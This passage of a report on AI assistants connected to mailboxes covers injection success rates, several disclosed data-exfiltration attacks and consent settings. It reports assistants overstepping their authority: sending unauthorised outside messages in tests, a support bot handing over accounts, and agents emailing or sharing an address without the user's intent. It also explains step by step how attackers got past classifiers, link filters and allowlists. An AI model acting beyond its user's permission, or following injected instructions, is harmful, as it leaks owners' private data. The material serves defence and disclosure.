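In the same study, assistants also overstepped when no one was attacking. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to contact an outsider, that she had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside communication needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

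Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Without instructions on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol sent unauthorised outside messages in 12.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%.

### Measured rates for 2026 models

Gray Swan collects injection attacks through public competitions, and Anthropic and OpenAI report results on sets of these attacks. Each rate below is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* quote most of the figures in the middle column.

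| Model | Set used by Anthropic, July | Set used by OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

The columns are not comparable. OpenAI's set is larger, with 1,810 attacks, and Sol, the only model in both columns, has a different rate in each. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

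A model's rank can depend on the test. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three in those tests but by far the least resistant to Gray Swan's attacks. TechRepublic notes that the percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use. OpenAI's later figure for Astra is 0.21%.

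How well an assistant resists these attempts also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. It also reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An owner therefore needs to know which product and protections a rate applies to. There is now less published evidence for mailboxes, because OpenAI has retired its "Connectors" test after recent models did too well on it.

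A low success rate can also mean that the tester was weak. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated testing services against ten real applications, including an email assistant connected to a simulated Gmail account. The services caused verified violations in 21.0–25.4% of their attempts and together succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. The other 28 may still be unsafe, because a better attacker might have succeeded there.

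### A low rate over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every attempt fails. Take Astra's rate of 0.21%, and suppose a stranger writes to an owner whose event-triggered task may send email without approval. OpenAI limits event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. If every message started its own run, the stranger's chance of at least one success would be:

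- 3.1% after 15 messages, or half an hour
- 50% after 330 messages, or 11 hours
- 78% after 720 messages, or one day

These figures illustrate the formula and do not predict results in a real mailbox. For example, OpenAI may group several events into one run, and a sender filter could stop them all. We can also check the formula against tests that report both a single-attempt rate and a rate for many attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

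| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

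The formula overestimates every time. One reason is that an average rate mixes easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in 10 of 100 situations and never in the other 90. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that at least one of ten attempts will succeed in 40% of situations. The actual figure is about 10%, because repeated attempts still fail in the other 90. For an owner whose setup is among the 10, however, the average greatly understates the risk.

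Attempted attacks can also affect one another. A model that has rejected a message will probably reject a close copy. Receiving a lot of hostile mail may also make it more cautious, as happened in Irarrázaval's public challenge.

An attacker who learns can succeed much more often than the formula implies. In the email-assistant experiment, a fixed rate of 0.67% over 45 attempts would give a 26% chance of success, but the tailored attacks reached 96.7%. The first tailored email worked in most cases, so repetition explains only part of the difference. A stranger writing to a real mailbox gets less feedback than the attacker in the experiment, because a failed attempt usually gets no reply. But he can test messages on his own account with the same assistant and send the mailbox's owner only the one that worked.

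## Documented leaks and losses through connected accounts

Security researchers have repeatedly extracted private email through AI assistants using the method in the invoice case. A hostile message arrives, the owner asks for help with her mail, and the assistant passes her data to someone else. The researchers did this to show that the attack worked, then reported the flaw to the company so it could fix it. Most documented losses to real people happened in other ways, such as through stolen tokens and a mail connector with a backdoor.

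A demonstration proves that an attack worked against one product at one time, but criminals may never have used it. An exploited weakness has victims, although outsiders may never learn how many.

### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

The table covers the main demonstrations against assistants with access to mail or customer records.

| Case | Trigger | Data within reach | Way out | Approval asked | Reported and fixed | Malicious use |
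|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An email | Anything in Copilot's context | An image request through a trusted Microsoft domain | None | January 2025; May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT's deep research) | An email | The connected Gmail account | A web address that the agent opened | None | 18 June 2025; early August 2025 | None confirmed |
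| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | A website contact form | Customer records | A trusted domain that had expired | None reported | 28 July 2025; 8 September 2025 | None reported |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | An email or a shared file | Connected accounts, chat history and memories | Web addresses that the agent opened | None | 26 September 2025; 16 December 2025 | None reported |
| Superhuman | An email | Other emails in the search results | An image request to a trusted Google domain | None | 5 December 2025; patches from 8 December to 11 January 2026 | None reported |
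| Codex (OpenAI) | An email | The emails under review | An image request to a Google form | None | 21 April 2026; fixed, date not published | None reported |
| Cross-account channel (ChatGPT) | A pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | The connected Gmail account | An internal service that different accounts could reach | None reported | Published September 2026; already closed | None reported |

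Researchers call most of these attacks zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the hostile message or follow a link. However, the victim usually has to ask the assistant for something. In the ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Superhuman demonstrations, an ordinary request for help with email was enough.

### Answers that load an image

An assistant's answer can include images. The user's browser loads each image from a web address, and the server at that address receives everything the address contains. If an injected instruction makes the model put private text into an image's address, the browser sends that text to the server as soon as the answer appears, even if the assistant doesn't have permission to send email.

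Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, found this exit in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft already had several safeguards in place. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, describes how it got past them:

1. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions failed to stop the email.
2. A safeguard against outside links missed the attacker's link. At this stage, the user would still have had to click it.
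3. The researchers used an image instead of a link. Browsers load images automatically, so the attack no longer needed a click.
4. The page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material, would have blocked the attacker's server. The request went through a Microsoft Teams domain on the list.

None of these safeguards compared Copilot's actions with the user's request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context. When the details came out in June 2025, Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that a dozen products had already had the same kind of flaw.

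PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a leak in Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant. A user asks the assistant to summarize the past hour's mail. One of the messages, which she hasn't opened, contains an attacker's instructions to the assistant. Following them, the assistant includes an image in its answer whose address contains text from her other emails, and loading the image sends that text to the attacker. In one test, a single answer leaked the full contents of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. In another, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

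Superhuman had a content security policy too, but its list of allowed domains included docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and accepts submissions through a web address, so when the browser requested an image from such an address, it submitted a form to the attacker. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) identifies this entry as the root cause. PromptArmor found the same weakness with images in Superhuman Go, a related product that connects to Gmail, Outlook and other services. In that case, the hostile text was on a public review site the user had asked about.

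PromptArmor published the Superhuman attack on 12 January 2026. In April, after Superhuman's fix had been made public, PromptArmor used the same kind of route to extract data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI had extended to everyday work with more than 90 new plugins and features. According to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, a user asked Codex to sort her email, and the complete contents of other messages, including legal correspondence and financial plans, ended up in the attacker's Google form. Codex did not display the emails during its review, so she had no chance to notice the one carrying the attack.

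### Addresses that the agent opens itself

ChatGPT's deep research mode can search both the web and a user's Gmail account to write a report. *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's account of its own research, describes an attack that exploits this combination. The test mailbox contained a genuine email with an employee's name and address, and a malicious one. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, the agent processed both emails. It then opened a web address that belonged to the attacker and contained the employee's details, without asking for confirmation or showing anything on the screen.

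The researchers needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent recognised a direct request for personal data as malicious, and it also refused when they presented the transfer as something the user wanted. When they gave it a suspicious address, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. Later versions of the email worked some of the time, and the final one worked every time in repeated tests. The researchers had refined that email against one agent, so its 100% success rate, like the rate for tailored emails in the email-assistant experiment, isn't comparable to the low rates that companies report for fixed sets of attacks.

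The agent runs on OpenAI's computers, so the data went straight from there to the attacker, and a company's own network filters and monitoring software could not inspect it. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open, although ChatGPT limited the addresses from which it would display images.

OpenAI responded to attacks of this type by barring ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it, so it couldn't add private data to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a way to send data out without altering any address. Radware sent OpenAI this finding on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the first fix.

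ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory. To keep memory and connectors apart, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector. But ChatGPT could still read a stored memory first and use a connector afterwards. In the demonstration, a user shared a file with ChatGPT once, and instructions from the file ended up in her saved memories. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each of her messages, even in new chats.

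Two other versions show what an attacker might do besides stealing a document. In one, the researchers changed a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give harmful advice. In the other, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server could then send the hostile message to each address, as Greshake and colleagues had predicted.

### A lapsed domain and a shared service

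Salesforce can store submissions to a company's website contact form as sales leads. Researchers at Noma, a security company, showed that an attacker could use such a form to send instructions to Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, without needing the victim's email address. As SecurityWeek describes the attack, when an employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead, the agent collects customer records and sends them to the attacker's server. One of the domains that Salesforce trusted had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data there.

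In September 2026, Check Point, another security company, published a way for data to leak through OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that can't contact other accounts' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that all containers could nevertheless reach an internal service that supplied software packages. A container could attach notes to items there, and a container from any account could retrieve those notes. Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard.

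eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways for the hostile instruction to reach the victim. She could paste a prompt from someone else, open a shared conversation, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another person has configured. An email was not among them. She then sent one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, and in the same turn it picked up the attacker's command from the internal service, retrieved data from her Gmail account and left the result for the attacker's account to collect. The attacker needed neither her password nor a server to receive the data.

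OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service involved out of use. The attack was a proof of concept, although TechRadar's headline implies that strangers had been reading people's mail. In the article, TechRadar tells readers that they will probably never face the attack.

### Fixes that close one exit

Between June 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed at least five exits from OpenAI's products:

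- Deep research opened a web address containing mailbox data.
- ChatGPT passed data out through addresses that it hadn't altered.
- ChatGPT's code environment had a hidden path to the public internet, which could carry out messages and uploaded files. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described it in March.
- Codex displayed an image whose address submitted a form.
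- Containers from different accounts exchanged data through the package service.

The data left by different routes, but in each case hostile text first got the model to do something the user hadn't asked for. Blocking one route didn't prevent that first step.

Microsoft also had to fix Copilot again a year after EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the security company Varonis combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search into an attack called SearchLeak. It required one click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which link filters were unlikely to flag, and could reach emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports that it could also reach security codes.

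Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak by recovering the expired domain and blocking its agents from sending output to any address outside a trusted list, according to The Hacker News (2025). An outsider can still put instructions into a contact form, and Agentforce may still follow them, for instance by giving an employee a misleading description of a customer.

Companies have good reason to start by securing the routes through which data can leave, because they can't guarantee that a model will ignore every hostile message. eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". A rule in ordinary code about where data may go doesn't depend on how a message is worded. But the company has to know every route, and its list of trusted destinations has to be right. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the main attack on Superhuman all sent data through a domain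 that the product trusted.

### From report to fix

Superhuman received PromptArmor's report on a Friday night and disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. It released its first full patch a day later but was still patching related flaws in January. Salesforce took 42 days to deploy its fix, according to Nudge Security's dates. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, even though the service that handles its bug reports had reproduced ZombieAgent within four days. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

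On 24 December 2025, PromptArmor reported that Notion's AI products could leak data through images, including images in mail drafts. Five days later, the reporting programme closed the case as "non-applicable".

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the company has dealt with it, to avoid giving criminals a working attack. Mailbox owners therefore get no warning while they are exposed. Their protection during those weeks depends on what they had already connected and what other limits were in place.

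### Why the owner saw no approval prompt

In the invoice case, the stranger wants the assistant to call send_email, and an owner who has asked to approve every email would see that call. An approval rule for outgoing mail would not have applied in the mailbox demonstrations, because none of them needed send_email. The data left when the assistant displayed an image, opened a web page or stored a note, which the products treated as part of answering a question.

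eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. For the cross-account attack this could have helped, if the setting also covered retrieving mail. The victim had asked about something else, so a request to open her Gmail account would have looked odd. It would have been less useful against ShadowLeak, where she had asked the agent to go through her mail and expected it to do so.

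### What the demonstrations leave open

Microsoft said that no attackers accessed sensitive user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The OECD's AI incident database has an entry on ShadowLeak, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, which records no confirmed exploitation. A language model generated that entry, so it is weak evidence. ShadowLeak also left nothing for the victim's company to find, and OpenAI was in the best position to know whether anyone else had used it.

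These cases are also not a representative sample, because Radware and PromptArmor sell protection against these attacks and have little reason to publish failed attacks. Several of the demonstrations are from 2025, and newer models resist injected instructions much better. But the Codex and cross-account cases are from 2026, so better models had not eliminated the problem by then.

### Losses with real victims

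In the first two of the five events below, an attacker bypassed the model's judgement. In the next two, an assistant misused its authority, in one case at an attacker's request, and the fifth event involved no attacker. None of the five was caused by indirect prompt injection.

| Event | What went wrong | Injection | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Attackers used stolen OAuth tokens | No | Theft of data from numerous companies, and access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes |
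| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | A mail connector copied every email to its developer | No | At least 1,643 downloads; number of victims unknown |
| Paperclip, April 2026 | An agent used a Gmail connection meant for another product | None mentioned | Unwanted emails from one user's account |
| Meta's support bot, April to June 2026 | The bot changed account details without checking who was asking | Attackers made their requests to the bot directly | 20,225 people affected |
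| Meta's Muse, September 2026 | The agent gave a buyer the seller's home address | No | A stranger arrived at the seller's building |

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Companies connect Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, to their Salesforce records and, in some cases, to their email. Between March and June 2025, attackers got into Salesloft's development platform and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE.

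*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers went on to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems, which could have led to further break-ins. On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. They could reach only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

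Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google later revoked the tokens for the email integration and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

The provider accepted the stolen tokens, so the attackers didn't have to persuade a model of anything. Their requests didn't pass through the chat product, so an approval prompt there would never have appeared. The damage depended on the scope of each token and how soon someone revoked it. The main danger of a standing grant is that a stolen token can keep working for months, as tokens stolen by June still did in August. Owners can remove that risk for the future by disconnecting accounts they no longer use.

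### A mail connector with a backdoor

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service, was also sending its developer's server a copy of every email. The copies included password resets, invoices and confidential documents. Postmark said the package was not its own (The Hacker News, 2025).

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the connector turned malicious in version 1.0.16. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September and attributes the copying to a single added line of code. A customer who had checked an earlier version could therefore have received the backdoor in a routine update.

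Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that hundreds of developers had built the connector into their work. ThaiCERT counted more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads happened within little more than a week. Neither is a count of victims, since one developer may download a package several times and never use it to send real mail.

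The assistant may have worked correctly throughout. Suppose the owner in the invoice case had used this connector, and had read and approved her reply to the supplier. The model's tool call would have listed only the supplier as a recipient. The connector would have added the hidden copy after that call, so an approval screen based on the call would not have shown it to her.

### A connection that another program inherited

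GitLab's *GHSA-gqqj-85qm-8qhf*, an April 2026 security advisory, contains a user's report about Paperclip, a program that manages AI agents. The user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT, but not to Paperclip or separately to Codex. An agent running under Paperclip still found the connection and sent a real email from the user's account. After the user stepped in to stop it, further emails went out to retract the first.

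The user had agreed to give ChatGPT access to the mailbox, and other software on the same account could then act with that permission. So a consent screen may not determine which programs will use a connection. This is one person's report of one setup, and it mentions no hostile message.

### Meta's support bot and the seized Instagram accounts

The largest of these events, by number of people affected, involved an assistant the victims hadn't chosen to use. Meta had set up an AI support bot to help people regain access to their Instagram accounts. The bot could add an email address to an account during a password reset. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that it did so without verifying who was asking. An attacker could then reset the password and lock the owner out.

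Instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. Meta said it had fixed the flaw, but The Next Web reported that attackers were still taking over accounts a day later.

The account takeovers probably began well before the method became widely known on 31 May. In the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later, and reports that 20,225 people were affected. The notice does not break down that total, so it may include people who never lost control of their accounts.

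This is a clear case of a confused deputy, since the bot used its own authority for whoever asked. It was not indirect prompt injection, because the attackers made their requests to the bot themselves. The software that changes an account's email address can require proof of ownership before it runs, whatever the bot has concluded from the conversation. That is a more direct remedy than improving the model's resistance to hostile text.

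### Muse and the home address

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out everyday tasks. Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him from Robb's account that Robb was there, but Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

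The buyer asked for the address, as buyers do, and Muse gave him this private information. He was an outsider, but he had no hostile purpose and his message contained no trick.

Whether Muse exceeded its permissions is less clear. Sood (*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton said that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood points out that this doesn't explain what happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots don't prove Muse ignored a limit. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb later said a standing setting for Marketplace messages had allowed the exchange. He had expected Muse to ask him again before it arranged a visit.

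If that account is right, the software may have worked as Meta designed it. Robb allowed it to reply to buyers and had in mind replies about the price and condition of a keyboard, but the same permission covered a reply containing his address. Gmail's permission to send mail has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit what a message can contain.

In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a separate problem with the same agent. Sensitive chat logs were open to the public, and finding them took no hacking skill. People who never connect a mailbox may still tell an agent things they wouldn't want strangers to see.

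### How common the attacks are

Google scanned the public web for injected instructions and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were unsophisticated. The scan is good evidence that people are trying these attacks outside laboratories, but the percentage doesn't show how many cases there were, and finding an instruction on a page doesn't prove that any assistant followed it.

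A web scan is a poor guide to private mailboxes for other reasons too. It covers only public pages, and outside researchers can't search other people's mail. An attacker who sends email can choose the victim, find out which assistant her company uses, and test the message on his own account first, whereas one who plants text on a web page has to wait for an assistant to visit and usually can't know which one it will be. Attacks in email could therefore be skilled even if those on the web are crude. A scan for commands would also miss some hostile emails because they contain only false claims.

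The best public evidence of real attacks through email is still the phishing emails that Barracuda found. They show that attackers have begun to target assistants, but not how many such emails arrive or how often they work. The small number of known victims could mean that assistants now resist most attempts, or that thieves had easier options. The attackers behind the Drift thefts, for example, used tokens from a single supplier to take data from numerous companies, without having to get a hostile email past a model.

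A proper count of these incidents would need records of both the messages that arrive and the actions that assistants take after processing them. Most AI companies have only the records of actions, plus any mail their users ask about. Google and Microsoft each run a large mail service and an assistant that works with it, so they are better placed than outside researchers to connect the two kinds of record. Microsoft drew on that kind of access for its statement about EchoLeak, but the statement covers only one flaw.

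## Asking the user before each operation

Matt Robb had allowed Muse to reply to buyers, and he expected it to ask again before arranging a visit. Per-operation consent would have let him decide about the visit separately. Under this approach, the assistant asks the user to allow or deny each action just before running it, whereas a provider's consent screen appears once, when the user connects the account.

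### From a held call to an answer

Suppose the model in the invoice case has followed the stranger's email and produced a call to forward the invoices. With per-operation consent, the call goes through five steps:

1. The application holds the call, so nothing has reached the mail provider yet.
2. It classifies the call, for instance as reading or changing data, and looks up the owner's settings and any policy her employer has set.
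3. If those settings require it, the application shows her a prompt that describes the action.
4. She allows the action, denies it, or saves an answer that also covers later actions.
5. The application runs the call or drops it, and the assistant carries on with the task.

A refusal stops one call but not necessarily the task. Microsoft says its agent Copilot Cowork skips a cancelled action and continues with the rest of the request. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, if the user stops its agent Spark from browsing the web, Spark may continue with a remote browser or a different tool. An owner who refuses to forward her invoices should cancel the whole task, because the agent may otherwise continue with the stranger's text still in the model's context.

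Products differ in which operations prompt, what the prompt shows, how long an answer lasts and how the user can take it back.

### Which operations prompt

ChatGPT has up to four settings, depending on the account and the app. The table shows what happens to the owner's request and the stranger's under each one, assuming the model tries to carry out both.

| ChatGPT setting | Reading her unread mail | Answering the supplier | Forwarding the invoices |
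|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if ChatGPT rates it low-risk | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs, unless a safety protection stops it |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing sharing settings, making a purchase and sharing sensitive financial information. Forwarding the invoices fits two of these, so "Allow low-risk actions" should at least bring it to her attention. But the list isn't complete, so she can't predict exactly which calls will prompt her. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions". Where OpenAI offers it, she has to select it for a particular app or connected account.

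Administrators of company workspaces may see other names for the settings. OpenAI lists "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask" as possible options there.

Anthropic attaches a permission to each tool, or operation, that a connector offers. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". By default, Claude can use the Gmail connector's read-only tools without approval but needs approval to use tools that write or delete.

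Anthropic's *Gmail* lists separate tools for creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending a new message. This gives the owner finer control than Gmail's scopes do. She could block forwarding and new messages but allow replies, so the assistant could still answer the supplier. But a reply to the stranger could contain the text of her invoices, so she would also want to approve each reply.

Whether "Needs approval" leads to a prompt now depends on a second setting, the mode. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out how the two combine, and adds a fourth permission, "Always ask", which the company is introducing gradually. Here is what would happen to the stranger's request:

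| Permission on the forwarding tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Forwards | Forwards | Forwards |
| Needs approval | Asks her | Forwards, unless an automated check flags it | Forwards |
| Always ask | Asks her | Asks her | Asks her |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In Auto mode, a tool set to "Always allow" normally skips the automated check as well, so choosing that setting removes the last review before an email is sent. Tools that a connector marks as destructive are the exception.

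The defaults have changed quickly. When Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, 9to5Google reported that it asked for approval by default. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in Auto mode for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the commitment to ask for approval before sending, replying or forwarding now applies only "outside Auto mode". The page also warns that the automated check can miss risky actions.

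If an owner on one of these plans has never changed her settings, the assistant may therefore send her invoices without asking. To approve every email herself, she has to either set the reply, forward and send tools to "Always ask", or choose Manual mode and make sure none of those tools is set to "Always allow".

Google and Microsoft describe which kinds of action need approval. Google's Gemini Spark is designed to ask before it sends communications, modifies the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms, so both emails in the invoice case should lead to a prompt. However, Google says that Gemini can make bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks without confirmation, and that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. Android Authority reported that Spark's onboarding screen included a warning that the agent could in some cases share sensitive information or make purchases without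 asking.

According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, Copilot either asks for approval or hands control back to the user before it makes payments, sends emails or messages to other people, submits personal information to outside websites, deletes files or changes account settings.

A connector can also gain operations after the user has chosen her settings. On Anthropic's developer platform, tools from MCP servers default to "always_ask", so a newly added tool can't run without approval. Anthropic's built-in agent tools default to "always_allow". ChatGPT's workspace controls can switch new actions on automatically.

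### What the prompt shows

A prompt that showed only "Send email" would look the same for the supplier's answer and the theft. To tell them apart, the owner needs to see the recipient, the text and any attachments.

ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI advises users to also check which account the action will use, which matters for someone who has connected both a personal and a work mailbox.

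Microsoft's documentation for the preview version of Copilot Cowork is more specific. For some actions, the prompt contains a full preview, such as the draft of an email. Medium- and high-risk actions carry a label, the approval button names the action ("Send" or "Post"), and "Show parameters" reveals the technical details. For an Outlook mail rule, the prompt shows what the rule will do. This extra detail is useful because the rule keeps acting on new messages after the conversation ends.

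The preview version also had an "Approve All" button for when several actions were waiting. If the reply to the supplier and the forwarded invoices were pending together, one click would approve both.

### How long an answer lasts

The shortest answer covers a single action. ChatGPT labels it "Allow" or "Allow once", and Claude's "Always ask" setting offers "Allow once" each time.

ChatGPT may also offer two longer-lasting answers. "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current action and future low-risk ones on the same connected account. "Always allow" covers supported future actions without asking again, but OpenAI restricts it to eligible personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected. It isn't available to members of managed workspaces, for connections that ChatGPT makes available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review.

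A saved answer is a standing grant. If the owner approves a harmless reply on Monday and saves that answer for all future email, the assistant can forward her invoices on Tuesday without asking.

Copilot's preview version limited "Don't ask again" to similar actions in the current conversation, so an answer would not carry over to a new one. This limit would help less in the invoice case, where the supplier's question and the stranger's request arrive in the same batch of unread mail. If the user chose "Don't ask again" for the reply, and Copilot treated forwarding as similar, it could carry out the theft seconds later without asking.

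Users have a similar choice when Claude works in Chrome. On a site that requires permission, they can allow one action or always allow actions on that site, according to Anthropic. On a webmail site, always allowing actions could cover reading, replying and forwarding.

If a Claude user sets a tool to "Always ask" and later picks "Always allow" from a prompt, even on a phone, the later choice overrides the earlier one.

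Scheduled tasks are harder because the user may not be there to answer. Copilot may ask for approvals during setup so a task can run unattended. Claude offers "Allow for all scheduled runs" for an individual task. In both cases, the user approves a kind of action before the emails that will shape it arrive, so she can't check the recipient or text of a message. If she hasn't given advance approval for a tool set to "Always ask", Claude's scheduled task may wait for her or finish without the tool. A supplier's email may then go unanswered, but that is a tolerable result of requiring her approval.

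### Taking an answer back

In ChatGPT, the owner can change the permission for one connected account or return it to the default without disconnecting the account. Copilot's preview version listed every "Don't ask again" answer in a side panel, which made forgotten approvals easier to find. For a whole connector, Microsoft distinguishes between switching it off, which pauses its use, and disconnecting it, which removes its access.

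An owner of an organisation's Claude account can restrict a connector's tools for everyone in the organisation, and members can't override this. For example, Anthropic suggests letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. On Enterprise plans, a member's role can also limit the tools, and the stricter limit applies.

Taking back an approval affects only later actions. Google tells Spark's users to undo the agent's actions in the relevant Workspace service, which works for a calendar event or a label but can't retrieve an email from someone else's mailbox.

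### Permissions in 21 research systems

Michael and Roesner searched the literature between April and early June 2026 and found 30 candidate alternatives to these menus. They kept the 21 that let an individual user's wishes shape what a tool-using agent may do: eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source system without a paper. They excluded designs that apply one policy to every user because people differ in what they want to share and with whom.

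Their taxonomy follows a policy from the user to the moment of action. Some systems use several approaches at the same stage.

| Stage | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the policy | The user states nothing | Plain language, secrecy labels, a fixed menu, or rules built from set parts | Anything, including the user's own code |
| Deriving the rule that the system applies | The system takes no user input | A model predicts the rule from the user's request, or a model or ordinary code translates her stated policy | The system uses her policy exactly as she gave it |
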